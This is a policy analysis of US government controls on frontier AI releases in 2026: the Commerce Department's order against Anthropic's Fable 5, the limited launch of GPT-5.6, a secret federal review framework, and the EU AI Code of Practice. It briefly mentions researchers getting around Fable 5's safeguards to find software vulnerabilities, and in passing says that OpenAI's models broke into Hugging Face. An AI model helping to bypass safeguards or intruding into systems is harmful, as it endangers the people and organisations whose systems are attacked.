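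This dispute concerned contract terms and did not involve a voluntary framework. But it showed other developers how the administration might treat a company that refused its demands, and it led many people to see the events of June as a continuation of the same conflict.

### How Anthropic lost and regained its models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of security partners. In a letter dated 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone.

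Amazon researchers had prompted the letter by getting around Fable 5's safeguards and using the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The two sides give very different accounts of what happened next. David Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that the company refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us" (IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the bypass exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

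On 30 June, Anthropic disclosed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. But every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran those tests itself, though it also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic probably has the stronger technical argument. There is no comparable evidence about who refused what in the hours before the letter.

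The company got its models back by training a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding work. Officials allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic made several commitments, including to look for and address security problems proactively (DW).

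Anthropic also published its own list of promises. The company said it would give officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, notify them quickly of serious bypasses of those safeguards, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work with competitors on a shared voluntary standard.

### How OpenAI limited GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

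OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. The company said it had accepted the limits as the best route to a broad release within weeks.

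CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given the green light. A White House official disputed the wording, saying "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview. That day, Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but he did not list them. He also said government testing was good if it was "understandable, fair and quick" (Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*).

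### What export controls can reach

The government used a legal power against Anthropic that Congress wrote mainly for goods and technical knowledge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for sensitive exports. Companies usually learn what needs a licence from public regulations, but the department can also send one company a private "is informed" letter saying that it now needs one. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the department sent Nvidia such letters about selling chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the tool familiar but the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

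Export law also applies when a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, because the release counts as an export to that person's home country. Whether the order was legal therefore depends on exactly what Anthropic was releasing.

The model's weights most clearly count as technology. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's own foreign staff, possibly including people needed to fix the problem. Rozenshtein suggests that some of the model's answers could also count, since the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. That would more easily justify blocking particular answers than banning every foreigner from using the model.

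The letter went further and restricted access to the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this stretches export law considerably. A user sends a question and gets a reply without seeing the weights or source code, and the department has classed cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

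The government's best response is probably to point to distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger one's replies. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay disputes this argument because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct its source code.

Whatever a court would decide, the controls do not cover American citizens and permanent residents. The order hurt Anthropic as badly as it did partly because the company could not verify its users' nationality. If it had been able to, it could have kept serving most of its domestic customers. Developers that add identity checks would have less to lose from a similar order. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a developer has published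 a model's weights, export controls work only at certain chokepoints.

### What procurement can reach

Procurement law gives the government power over its own purchases and some power over its suppliers. In April, while the court cases continued, the designation barred Anthropic from Defense Department contracts and barred contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and other agencies could still buy it (MeriTalk), so the restrictions were much narrower than Hegseth had announced.

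A supply chain risk designation can drive away a developer's private customers even though it can't take a model off the market. A contractor may find it easier to drop Claude altogether than to keep it out of one part of the business. The trade association CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling had widened what counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

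### What the president cannot do without Congress

Trump could not lawfully create a general licensing system for AI models by order alone, because no federal statute requires developers to seek approval before a release. He can tell agencies to use their existing powers, but each is narrower than a general licensing system. Export controls concern foreigners, and procurement concerns what the government buys.

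Sanctions law is broader in some ways, since the Treasury has used it to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Harvard essay concludes that no single legal regime clearly supports what the Commerce Department did.

These gaps matter less in practice because frontier developers sell worldwide and employ many foreigners. An order about foreigners can therefore also stop a launch at home.

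### Why a company might comply without suing

Anthropic complied with the order at once and then negotiated, which may seem odd given how weak the government's case looked. Legion Legaltech, another company, challenged the order in court on 23 June. Anthropic had sued over the supply chain designations, so it was not opposed to litigation in general.

Time is probably the main explanation. Wilfully breaking export controls is a crime, so the company had to obey them while it contested them. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions made under it from much of the law normally used to challenge federal agencies, and judges tend to defer to officials on national security. In the supply chain case, Anthropic sued on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction in late March. An equally quick win in June would have come at about the time the Commerce Department lifted the controls anyway.

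Suing would also have antagonised people whose help Anthropic would need again, because the same department includes CAISI, which tests Anthropic's models. Officials had their own reason to settle because, as Rozenshtein points out, a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

### The argument over de facto licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". In his view, the administration's steps together let it set standards for models, choose who gets early access and decide when they can be released to the public, though no single step created a licensing regime. Every developer saw what happened to Anthropic, so officials do not have to repeat the threat.

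People who usually disagree with his left-leaning think tank have said much the same. The Cato Institute (2026) called the system licensing in disguise. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group on the right, made the more practical complaint that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company must do to get approval. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the GPT-5.6 episode settled whether officials had singled Anthropic out.

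Conner wrote about the subject again in October. *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare, lists questions about the August framework that still had no public answer, such as which models it covered. Because Conner wrote both pieces, they count as one opinion.

The administration argues that participation remains a choice. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, and the official who spoke to Axios in July said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI's case partly supports this. The company received a request, not a legal order, and Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's withdrawal. OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, that tests can't capture every way people might use a model. But according to the Center for American Progress, Altman wrote that the company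 had planned an open launch and changed the plan at the government's request.

The best way to tell whether a government request is really a requirement is to see what happens to a company that refuses. By Sacks' account, Anthropic refused, and the Commerce Department then imposed a licence requirement. This is a single case, and the administration already disliked Anthropic. Officials might have treated OpenAI more gently, but its executives could not count on that.

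"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of how the government treated the most capable models in June and July. It is too early to say the same of the August framework, because no developer is publicly known to have refused a request under it.

### Whether testing should be mandatory

Some people accept much of this criticism and conclude that the government needs more formal power. A voluntary scheme cannot bind a developer that doesn't want to join, and that developer's models may be the ones that most need testing. On 10 June, two days before his company received the letter, Dario Amodei called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" (Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Just Security). The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and the use of AI to speed up research that adds to those risks.

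Anthropic kept this position when the government took its models off the market. The company objected to how the government had used its power, but its statement that evening said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, adds that officials have no proportionate remedy when they find a problem. A law could provide one, for example by letting them restrict a single feature while the developer fixes it. Part of a mandatory system may already exist. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observes that such a system would need a benchmark for dangerous capabilities like the one in the June order.

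The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, made the opposite case in May. It feared that a government with coercive power could restrict models to extract political concessions, and argued that officials didn't need such power because developers already let CAISI test their models (James Madison Institute). The second argument became weaker in June, when the Commerce Department used coercive power despite CAISI's agreement with Anthropic. The fear of political abuse is harder to answer. Conner shares it, and gives the example of an administration that lets only one party's national committee use a new model before an election. He proposes a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. That seems safer than improvised powers, provided that a future Congress and the courts enforce the limits.

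### What companies would have done anyway

A developer that gives officials a model after they threaten it might have done so anyway. CAISI already had testing agreements with five developers before the events of June, two from 2024 and three from May 2026. Anthropic says it spent weeks before Fable 5's launch testing the safeguards with the government and others. Most of the testing would probably have happened without the events of June.

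Even the earlier agreements do not show what companies would do without pressure. The companies signed the 2024 agreements while President Biden's order on sharing test results was in force. By May 2026, developers had seen the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and knew the White House was considering its own order.

Government pressure and model capability rose together in the spring of 2026, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Anthropic restricted the first version of Mythos in April without a government order, and a developer with a model as good at hacking as Mythos has reasons to be careful whatever officials say.

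| Conduct | Before 12 June | Afterwards | Likely effect of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official testing before release | OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024; three more agreed in May 2026 | Continued, with more staff and access promised | Small |
| Launch date | The developer decided | OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6's public launch by 13 days | Large |
| Safeguards | The developer decided, with advice from testers | Anthropic added a classifier; OpenAI made unspecified changes | Large for Anthropic, unclear for OpenAI |
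| Anthropic's promises to the government | Nearly two years of cooperation | Four published commitments | Unclear, because they mix existing work with new proposals |

Pressure seems to have had the most effect on decisions that companies prefer to control themselves, such as launch dates, and probably had less effect on whether they allow testing. A forecaster who counts every government test as a response to pressure will overestimate the effect of threats.

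### When companies comply and when they resist

Under government pressure, Anthropic rejected the Defense Department's terms and went to court, but within the same four months it obeyed the Commerce Department and negotiated. The Defense Department wanted the company to give up two publicly stated limits on the use of its models, and no technical change could have met that demand. The Commerce Department wanted a problem fixed, which Anthropic could do in about two weeks. Refusing the Defense Department also cost much less than refusing the Commerce Department would have, because Anthropic could lose military business and still sell to everyone else.

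A company is more likely to comply with an order that takes effect immediately, affects its main product and doesn't require it to abandon a public principle. It is more likely to resist a demand that is open-ended or conflicts with what it has told its staff and customers.

Competitors also influence the decision, because a developer that refuses the government may lose business to them. OpenAI signed an agreement to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress.

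Anthropic and OpenAI both complied in June without consenting. Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding, and OpenAI said it did not want its limited release to become normal practice. Companies that comply without consenting may do what officials ask with one model and fight the same request for the next. They may also become more guarded with testers if they think the results could be used against them.

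Pressure could still make developers want predictable rules and so lead them to join the August framework. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concluded that, until Congress acts, American developers risk losing their flagship products with little notice. OpenAI said it had accepted the limited preview partly because it was working with the administration on a repeatable process, and Altman expected the next release to go more smoothly.

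Anthropic had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years and still lost its models, though cooperation did help it get them back. It is therefore doubtful how much a framework can offer developers. A developer might reasonably join hoping to shorten a dispute with officials, but it has little reason to expect joining to prevent one.

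## Whether publishing the rules affects who joins

A written framework can make officials more predictable, but only to companies that have read it. The White House showed the August framework to a group of mostly large companies and refused to publish it. A developer that has read the framework faces a different decision from one that hasn't, so secrecy may affect which companies join as well as how many.

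### Who has seen the August framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On Monday 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete and said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three. The next day, staff went through the text with industry representatives.

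No official list of the invited companies is public. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) counted more than ten, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the three that had seen the draft. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, names the same six. But Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Both accounts could be right, because Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) mentions several meetings that day.

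*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of these conversations. Nvidia took part even though it publishes open-weight models, which suggests that a company's size mattered more than whether it releases its weights.

The text may not have been final. Forlini (2026) called it the "current draft" on the day of the meeting, and Gao reported that attendees discussed whether they needed another meeting to settle details. Nolan wrote that the companies agreed to the arrangement, but this was at most an endorsement, since nobody has reported that they signed anything or promised to submit a particular model.

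The June order makes the benchmark and the threshold for covered models secret, but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, the official replied that material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone.

### The attempts to obtain the text

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy nonprofit, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led the coalition. In Stan's summary of the letter, they argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers while everyone else works without knowing the rules. Gao reports that five Democratic senators had written before the August meeting to ask what criteria officials used to assess models.

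The White House could ignore both letters more easily than a lawsuit. The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent requests to four agencies on 7 August. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies taking part and the framework's legal authority, and for the same information about the Gold Eagle clearinghouse.

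The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), no agency had released anything by 1 September, when the group sued. It asked the court to order the records released by 30 September.

The government first produced 132 pages, almost all blanked out. Marcus found little in them except the names of two officials who had joined the discussions (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Protect Democracy narrowed its request on 15 September, but on 30 October the government withheld everything it had found in response, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

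The refusal came with an index of the withheld records, which is now the best public evidence about the framework as a document. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the index lists 30 records totaling 60 pages.

| Withheld record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
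| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects national security, and the government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to it. Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps confidential, in this case the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. Exemption 5 covers presidential communications, legal advice and officials' internal deliberations.

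Some of these claims look weak for the framework itself. Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, and in August an official spoke of the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, or it may contain a classified passage on the threshold. Exemption 5 mainly covers discussion inside the government, so it seems a poor fit for a finished text that officials had gone through with company staff. A judge can read the document privately and decide, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

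The latest message about trusted partners is dated nearly seven weeks after the framework was finished, so officials were still clearing organisations to use at least one covered model before its release. The index does not name the developers, and the clearances began in June, before the framework existed. Still, this message is the clearest public sign that early access continued after August.

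### What a developer needs to know before it decides

A seven-page text has little room for detail, and the June order lists six subjects for the access rules alone, from insider risk to intellectual property. Even companies at the briefing may therefore lack some of the answers they need. If the text were published, other companies would learn only what it contains.

| Detail | What is publicly known | Large company that was briefed | Small company that was not |
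|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Classified; officials share it "as appropriate" | Can assume its best model is covered and ask about the rest | Must tell officials about an unreleased model to find out whether it is covered |
| Length and start of review | Up to 30 days; not known what starts the clock, or whether a revised model restarts it | Can agree dates with officials and plan the launch around them | Has to allow for the full 30 days, or longer |
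| Who sees the model | Officials from several parts of the administration | Can ask which offices and negotiate safeguards | Has to trust unnamed people with its main asset |
| What follows a bad result | Not known | Can use the negotiations of June 2026 as a guide | Can't tell whether to expect advice, a delay or a ban |
| Appeal | None in the order | Can telephone a cabinet secretary | Depends on a written procedure that may not exist |
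| Liability | Not known who pays if a model leaks, or whether people suing the company could obtain test results | Can afford lawyers and survive a loss | Could be ruined by one leak |
| Exit | Not known whether officials delete a model if the company withdraws | May stay in to protect its relations with officials | Might try the framework with one model if it knew it could leave |

Uncertainty about delay can keep a company out even when the true delay is short. Suppose joining would reduce a developer's risk of a 19-day restriction by 50 percentage points, which would save it 9.5 days of sales on average. A developer that has seen the rules knows that the review will delay its launch by 5 days, so it joins. An otherwise identical developer that has not seen the rules thinks delays of 5 and 30 days are equally likely, so it expects to lose 17.5 days and stays out.

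Publishing the rules would persuade the second developer to join. But if the true delay were 30 days, publication would only confirm that developer's fears, and could deter a third developer that had expected 5 days. So publishing the rules leads more developers to join only when the terms are better than outsiders expect.

Axios reported a leaked detail that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. It didn't specify whose employees, which someone at the briefing could have settled by asking. Nolan thinks it seems to mean the developer's own staff, and Protect Democracy reads it the same way. If they are right, a developer would lose some or all internal use of its newest model for up to a month. Developers use unreleased models for their own work, so losing access could hurt them more than the delayed launch.

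Appeals matter more to small companies because large ones can complain informally. Gao reports that the White House had not put any single department in charge, and that the national cyber director and the treasury and commerce secretaries were leading the work together. A chief executive who knows all three can complain to any of them, while a start-up may struggle to find out which one made the decision.

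For the largest developers, the secrecy of the rules probably matters less than the pressure to join, because a developer that feels it cannot refuse will take part whatever the seven pages contain. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the White House was running a system of "soft compliance", which is close to what other critics call de facto licensing.

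Secrecy may also keep out few companies today, because most small developers have no model advanced enough to be covered. It is a bigger obstacle for a closed-model developer that is catching up with the leaders and wasn't invited in August. That developer can ask the government about its next model, but it would have to do so without knowing the terms.

### What customers and investors want to know

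Two business witnesses supported Protect Democracy's lawsuit. Their statements are only indirect evidence about who will join, because neither witness runs a frontier developer and both testified for the side that wants disclosure. But the statements do explain why a developer might value a public list of participants.

In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), Rothrock describes running Legion LegalTech, a small company that builds software for litigators on frontier models. Legion lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 for 18 days in June without notice. Switching models sets its work back by weeks, so before choosing one, Rothrock wants to know whether the government has reviewed it, whether its developer takes part in the framework and whether officials could suspend it. He was also considering moving some of his few engineers onto backup systems, but couldn't tell whether that would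 be prudent without knowing the rules.

If many customers think this way, visible participation would help a developer sell its models. At present a developer can announce that it takes part, but customers can't check what the review involved. Some smaller and open-weight developers told Nolan they fear that customers might move to closed models that look "government-approved", and the framework gives an open-weight developer no way to earn the same approval.

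Secret rules also deter investors, Chavez (2026) argues in *Declaration of Tom Chavez*. He is a partner in super{set}, a firm that creates and funds AI start-ups. He had built companies under strict privacy laws and found the laws manageable because anyone could read them. Some of his companies existed only because published rules created demand for help with compliance. When rules are secret, he argues, only established companies know what officials want, so investors become reluctant to back start-ups that would challenge them. That could reduce the number of developers that ever get close to the threshold.

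California state senator Josh Becker told the court that the legislature was considering AI standards on subjects the federal framework reportedly covers, and that it "cannot harmonize with what it cannot see" (Protect Democracy). So a developer that joins the framework may later have to satisfy a state rule that duplicates or contradicts it.

### The case for keeping it secret

Secrecy is easiest to defend for the benchmark. A developer might want its model to score below the threshold so that the model is not covered, and knowing the test questions would help it train the model to fail them. With most published tests, the worry is that developers will train their models to score well. Publishing the questions could also reveal weaknesses in real computer systems, and a detailed account of the tests would show attackers what the government cannot yet detect.

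There is also a good argument for keeping the names of trusted partners secret. Thieves could use a public list to find out which organisations had access to an unreleased model. According to the government's index, officials also derived the partners from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted. If those lists became public, a developer might refuse to hand over the next one, so secrecy on this point may increase uptake.

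Protect Democracy answers that it never asked for the tests. Its *Complaint* (2026) excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds and requests the "procedural and contractual architecture", including the terms of participation and the criteria for granting access. Similarly, an examination board publishes an exam's length, marking process and appeals procedure but keeps the questions secret.

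Americans for Responsible Innovation compares the framework with bank regulation, where it says outside auditors critically need to understand how regulators define a violation. The comparison is good because bank supervisors publish their rules but keep their findings about individual banks confidential.

Jake Taylor, CAISI's founding director, goes further. According to Protect Democracy's memorandum, he argued in August that the government should create public, standardised testing tools because trusted, independent standards were worth the risk of disclosure. His argument is harder to accept for a test of hacking ability, though officials could publish practice questions and keep the real ones secret.

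Publishing the procedure would also help people outside the participating companies. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, independent evaluators published a detailed analysis within weeks. But neither they nor other developers can tell whether the federal review tests for the same kind of failure, or whether the fixes they are working on conflict with federal requirements.

The case for publishing the procedure seems stronger than the case against. Officials could remove anything that describes a test, a storage site or a customer and release the rest. They told Protect Democracy that no part of the 60 pages could be separated and released. That is hard to believe of the rules on deadlines or appeals, if there are any. Whether to name the partners is harder to decide, and publishing the criteria for choosing them would be a reasonable compromise.

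### Vague texts are easier to sign

A company that has already read the framework would learn nothing from its publication, but journalists, customers and competitors could then compare the company's conduct with its promises. That scrutiny is welcome to a company that intends to comply but awkward for one that wants leeway. Publication could therefore deter some of the companies that were briefed, while attracting others.

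How detailed the rules are matters separately from whether they are secret. The White House accord is public but vague, and the August framework, judging by the leaks, is secret and vague. A vague text is easier to sign because each company can interpret it as a description of what it already does.

Suppose there are ten developers. Four already give outside testers 30 days with each new model, and the other six give them 3 days. The government can ask for "appropriate" outside testing or for 30 days:

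| | "Appropriate" testing | At least 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that sign | 10 | 5 |
| Signatories already giving 30 days | 4 | 4 |
| Signatories that change their conduct | 0 | 1 |
| Chance that a signatory gives 30 days, if all keep their promises | 40% | 100% |

All ten developers sign the vague text, so a signature doesn't show which of them give testers 30 days. Only five sign the detailed text: the four that already gave 30 days and one that is willing to change. The refusals also show which five developers were not prepared to give testers that long.

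This is a reason to prefer detailed rules only if the details are sensible. Experts disagree about how to test frontier models, and a fixed 30-day period might be too long for a minor update and too short for a major release. A careful developer could refuse to sign because of one badly written clause, and outsiders might wrongly conclude that it did not care about safety. A vague text can also be a first step towards more specific commitments. The accord's signatories, for example, later agreed to deadlines.

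The real cases give only limited support to the idea that detailed rules make developers less likely to join. The clearest is the June order, where cutting one precise term, the maximum access period, from 90 days to 30 seems to have won over enough of the industry. But the access period was also a real burden, so this case doesn't show whether stating the term clearly or the burden itself had reduced support.

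Signature counts are no more conclusive. The EU code, a detailed public text, has far more signatories than the one-page accord, which seems to contradict the argument. But a much wider range of companies could sign the EU code, and it was backed by a law. The August framework has no public count to compare.

A court order to release the framework would be a better test, because it would change how many people could read the rules without changing the rules themselves. If closed-model developers that missed the August briefing then began submitting models, secrecy had probably been keeping them out. If the briefed companies became more reluctant to take part, they had probably valued the privacy. Outsiders could observe either effect only if the government or the companies disclosed who was taking part.

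## Who signs when a law stands behind the voluntary text

The EU code is public, like the White House accord, but it is much more detailed and is backed by a law, the EU's AI Act. A developer that refuses to sign the code still has duties under the Act, while one that stays out of the accord has no duties under it. The code therefore shows how companies behave when refusing to sign doesn't remove their legal duties.

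### How the code relates to the AI Act

The AI Act applies to every company, including American ones, that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

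The Act leaves open how to do most of this. The code provides specific steps, which the European Commission accepts as a way to demonstrate compliance. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing reduces a company's paperwork and gives it more legal certainty than other methods would.

A developer considering the code is therefore choosing how to prove that it meets its duties. Signing pays if

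**cost of the code's measures < cost of the company's own measures + cost of proving they are good enough**

Suppose the code's measures would cost Larkspur, the invented developer, €20 million a year. Complying with the AI Act by its own methods would cost €15 million, plus €8 million for lawyers and for answering the regulator's questions, so signing would save it €3 million. Without the AI Act, Larkspur could skip all these measures, and signing would cost it €20 million. A company might therefore sign a text in the EU that it would refuse to sign in the US.

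### The three chapters and what signing gains

Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, which has three chapters:

- Transparency contains a standard form on which a provider documents its model.
- Copyright covers matters such as respecting websites' instructions to keep automated data collectors out, and handling complaints from rights holders.
- Safety and Security applies only to providers of the most advanced models. It covers risk assessment, safety policies, security and incident reporting, as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* summarises it.

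The safety chapter commits signatories to much more than the accord does. Signatories send a report on each new model's risks to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules for these models. They normally bring in outside evaluators, and they report serious incidents within days. Officials get none of this information under the accord.

Signatories also gain some influence through a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently. The AI Act requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

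EU officials said companies that don't sign the code might face greater scrutiny, according to BABL AI's *Meta Refuses to Sign EU’s AI Code, Citing Legal Overreach* (2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The Commission's guidelines suggest that these companies compare their own measures with the code's and explain the gaps, which makes the code hard to ignore even for a company that rejects it.

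### Who signed and who refused

The Commission announced about 26 signatories on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026 its list had 21. Eight of the original signatories, all small organisations, were no longer on it, and AI Studio Delta, Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA had joined. Some of the small organisations may not have had a general-purpose model of their own, in which case the code would have been of little use to them. All the large developers on the first list remained.

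Xinhua's figure of more than 180 signatories is for a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, which many companies that don't build models can also sign.

The large American companies make an interesting comparison with the accord:

| Company | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Google | All three chapters | Signed |
| OpenAI | All three chapters | Signed |
| Anthropic | All three chapters | Signed |
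| Microsoft | All three chapters | Did not sign |
| Amazon | All three chapters | Did not sign |
| xAI | Safety and Security only | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed, after drafting it |
| Nvidia | Not on the list | Signed |

Microsoft and Amazon signed the code but not the less demanding accord, so a preference for undemanding texts alone doesn't explain who signs. Three companies signed both in full, so we can't learn much about what makes signing attractive to them by comparing the two texts.

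OpenAI saw the code as a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign but still needed to read the documents, in an interview republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He also welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry. Since Microsoft expected to sign before reading the text, it was probably thinking more about its relationship with the regulator than about particular clauses.

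Mistral, a French developer, asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years. The Commission declined, and Mistral signed the code anyway. Signing is weak evidence that a company likes the rules, because it may only see the code as the easiest way to comply with them.

### Why Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code, eight days after the Commission published it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025)). He also argued that it would slow AI progress in Europe and hurt European companies.

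Kaplan's claim about scope conflicts with the code's own text. The law firm Paul, Weiss quotes a passage describing the code as guidance that helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". The code adds no legal duty, because a company can decline to sign and comply with the Act in another way. But Kaplan is partly right, because a company that signs accepts specific steps, such as deadlines for incident reports, where the Act has only a general requirement. Meta could reasonably have expected a regulator to come to treat those steps as the minimum.

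Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects providers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters another way. He is a lawyer who represents AI providers in their dealings with the EU, so he sees the requests first-hand. If he is right, refusing to sign spared Meta less than it may have hoped.

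Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty is harder to accept, since the code's main attraction is supposed to be certainty. But a signatory still has to interpret the code's more general terms and can't be sure the AI Office will agree with its interpretation.

xAI took a position between signing and refusing. On 31 July 2025 it said it would sign the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright terms were too broad (LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs EU AI Act’s Code of Practice on Safety*). xAI still has to meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties, but without the code's help in proving it.

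### Where enforcement stands in late 2026

When the first companies signed, the Commission could not yet fine anyone. Its powers over these providers began on 2 August 2026, and providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order a company to correct a problem (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also have a model withdrawn from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of $200 billion, roughly Meta's size, 3% would be $6 billion.

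The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor their models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer.

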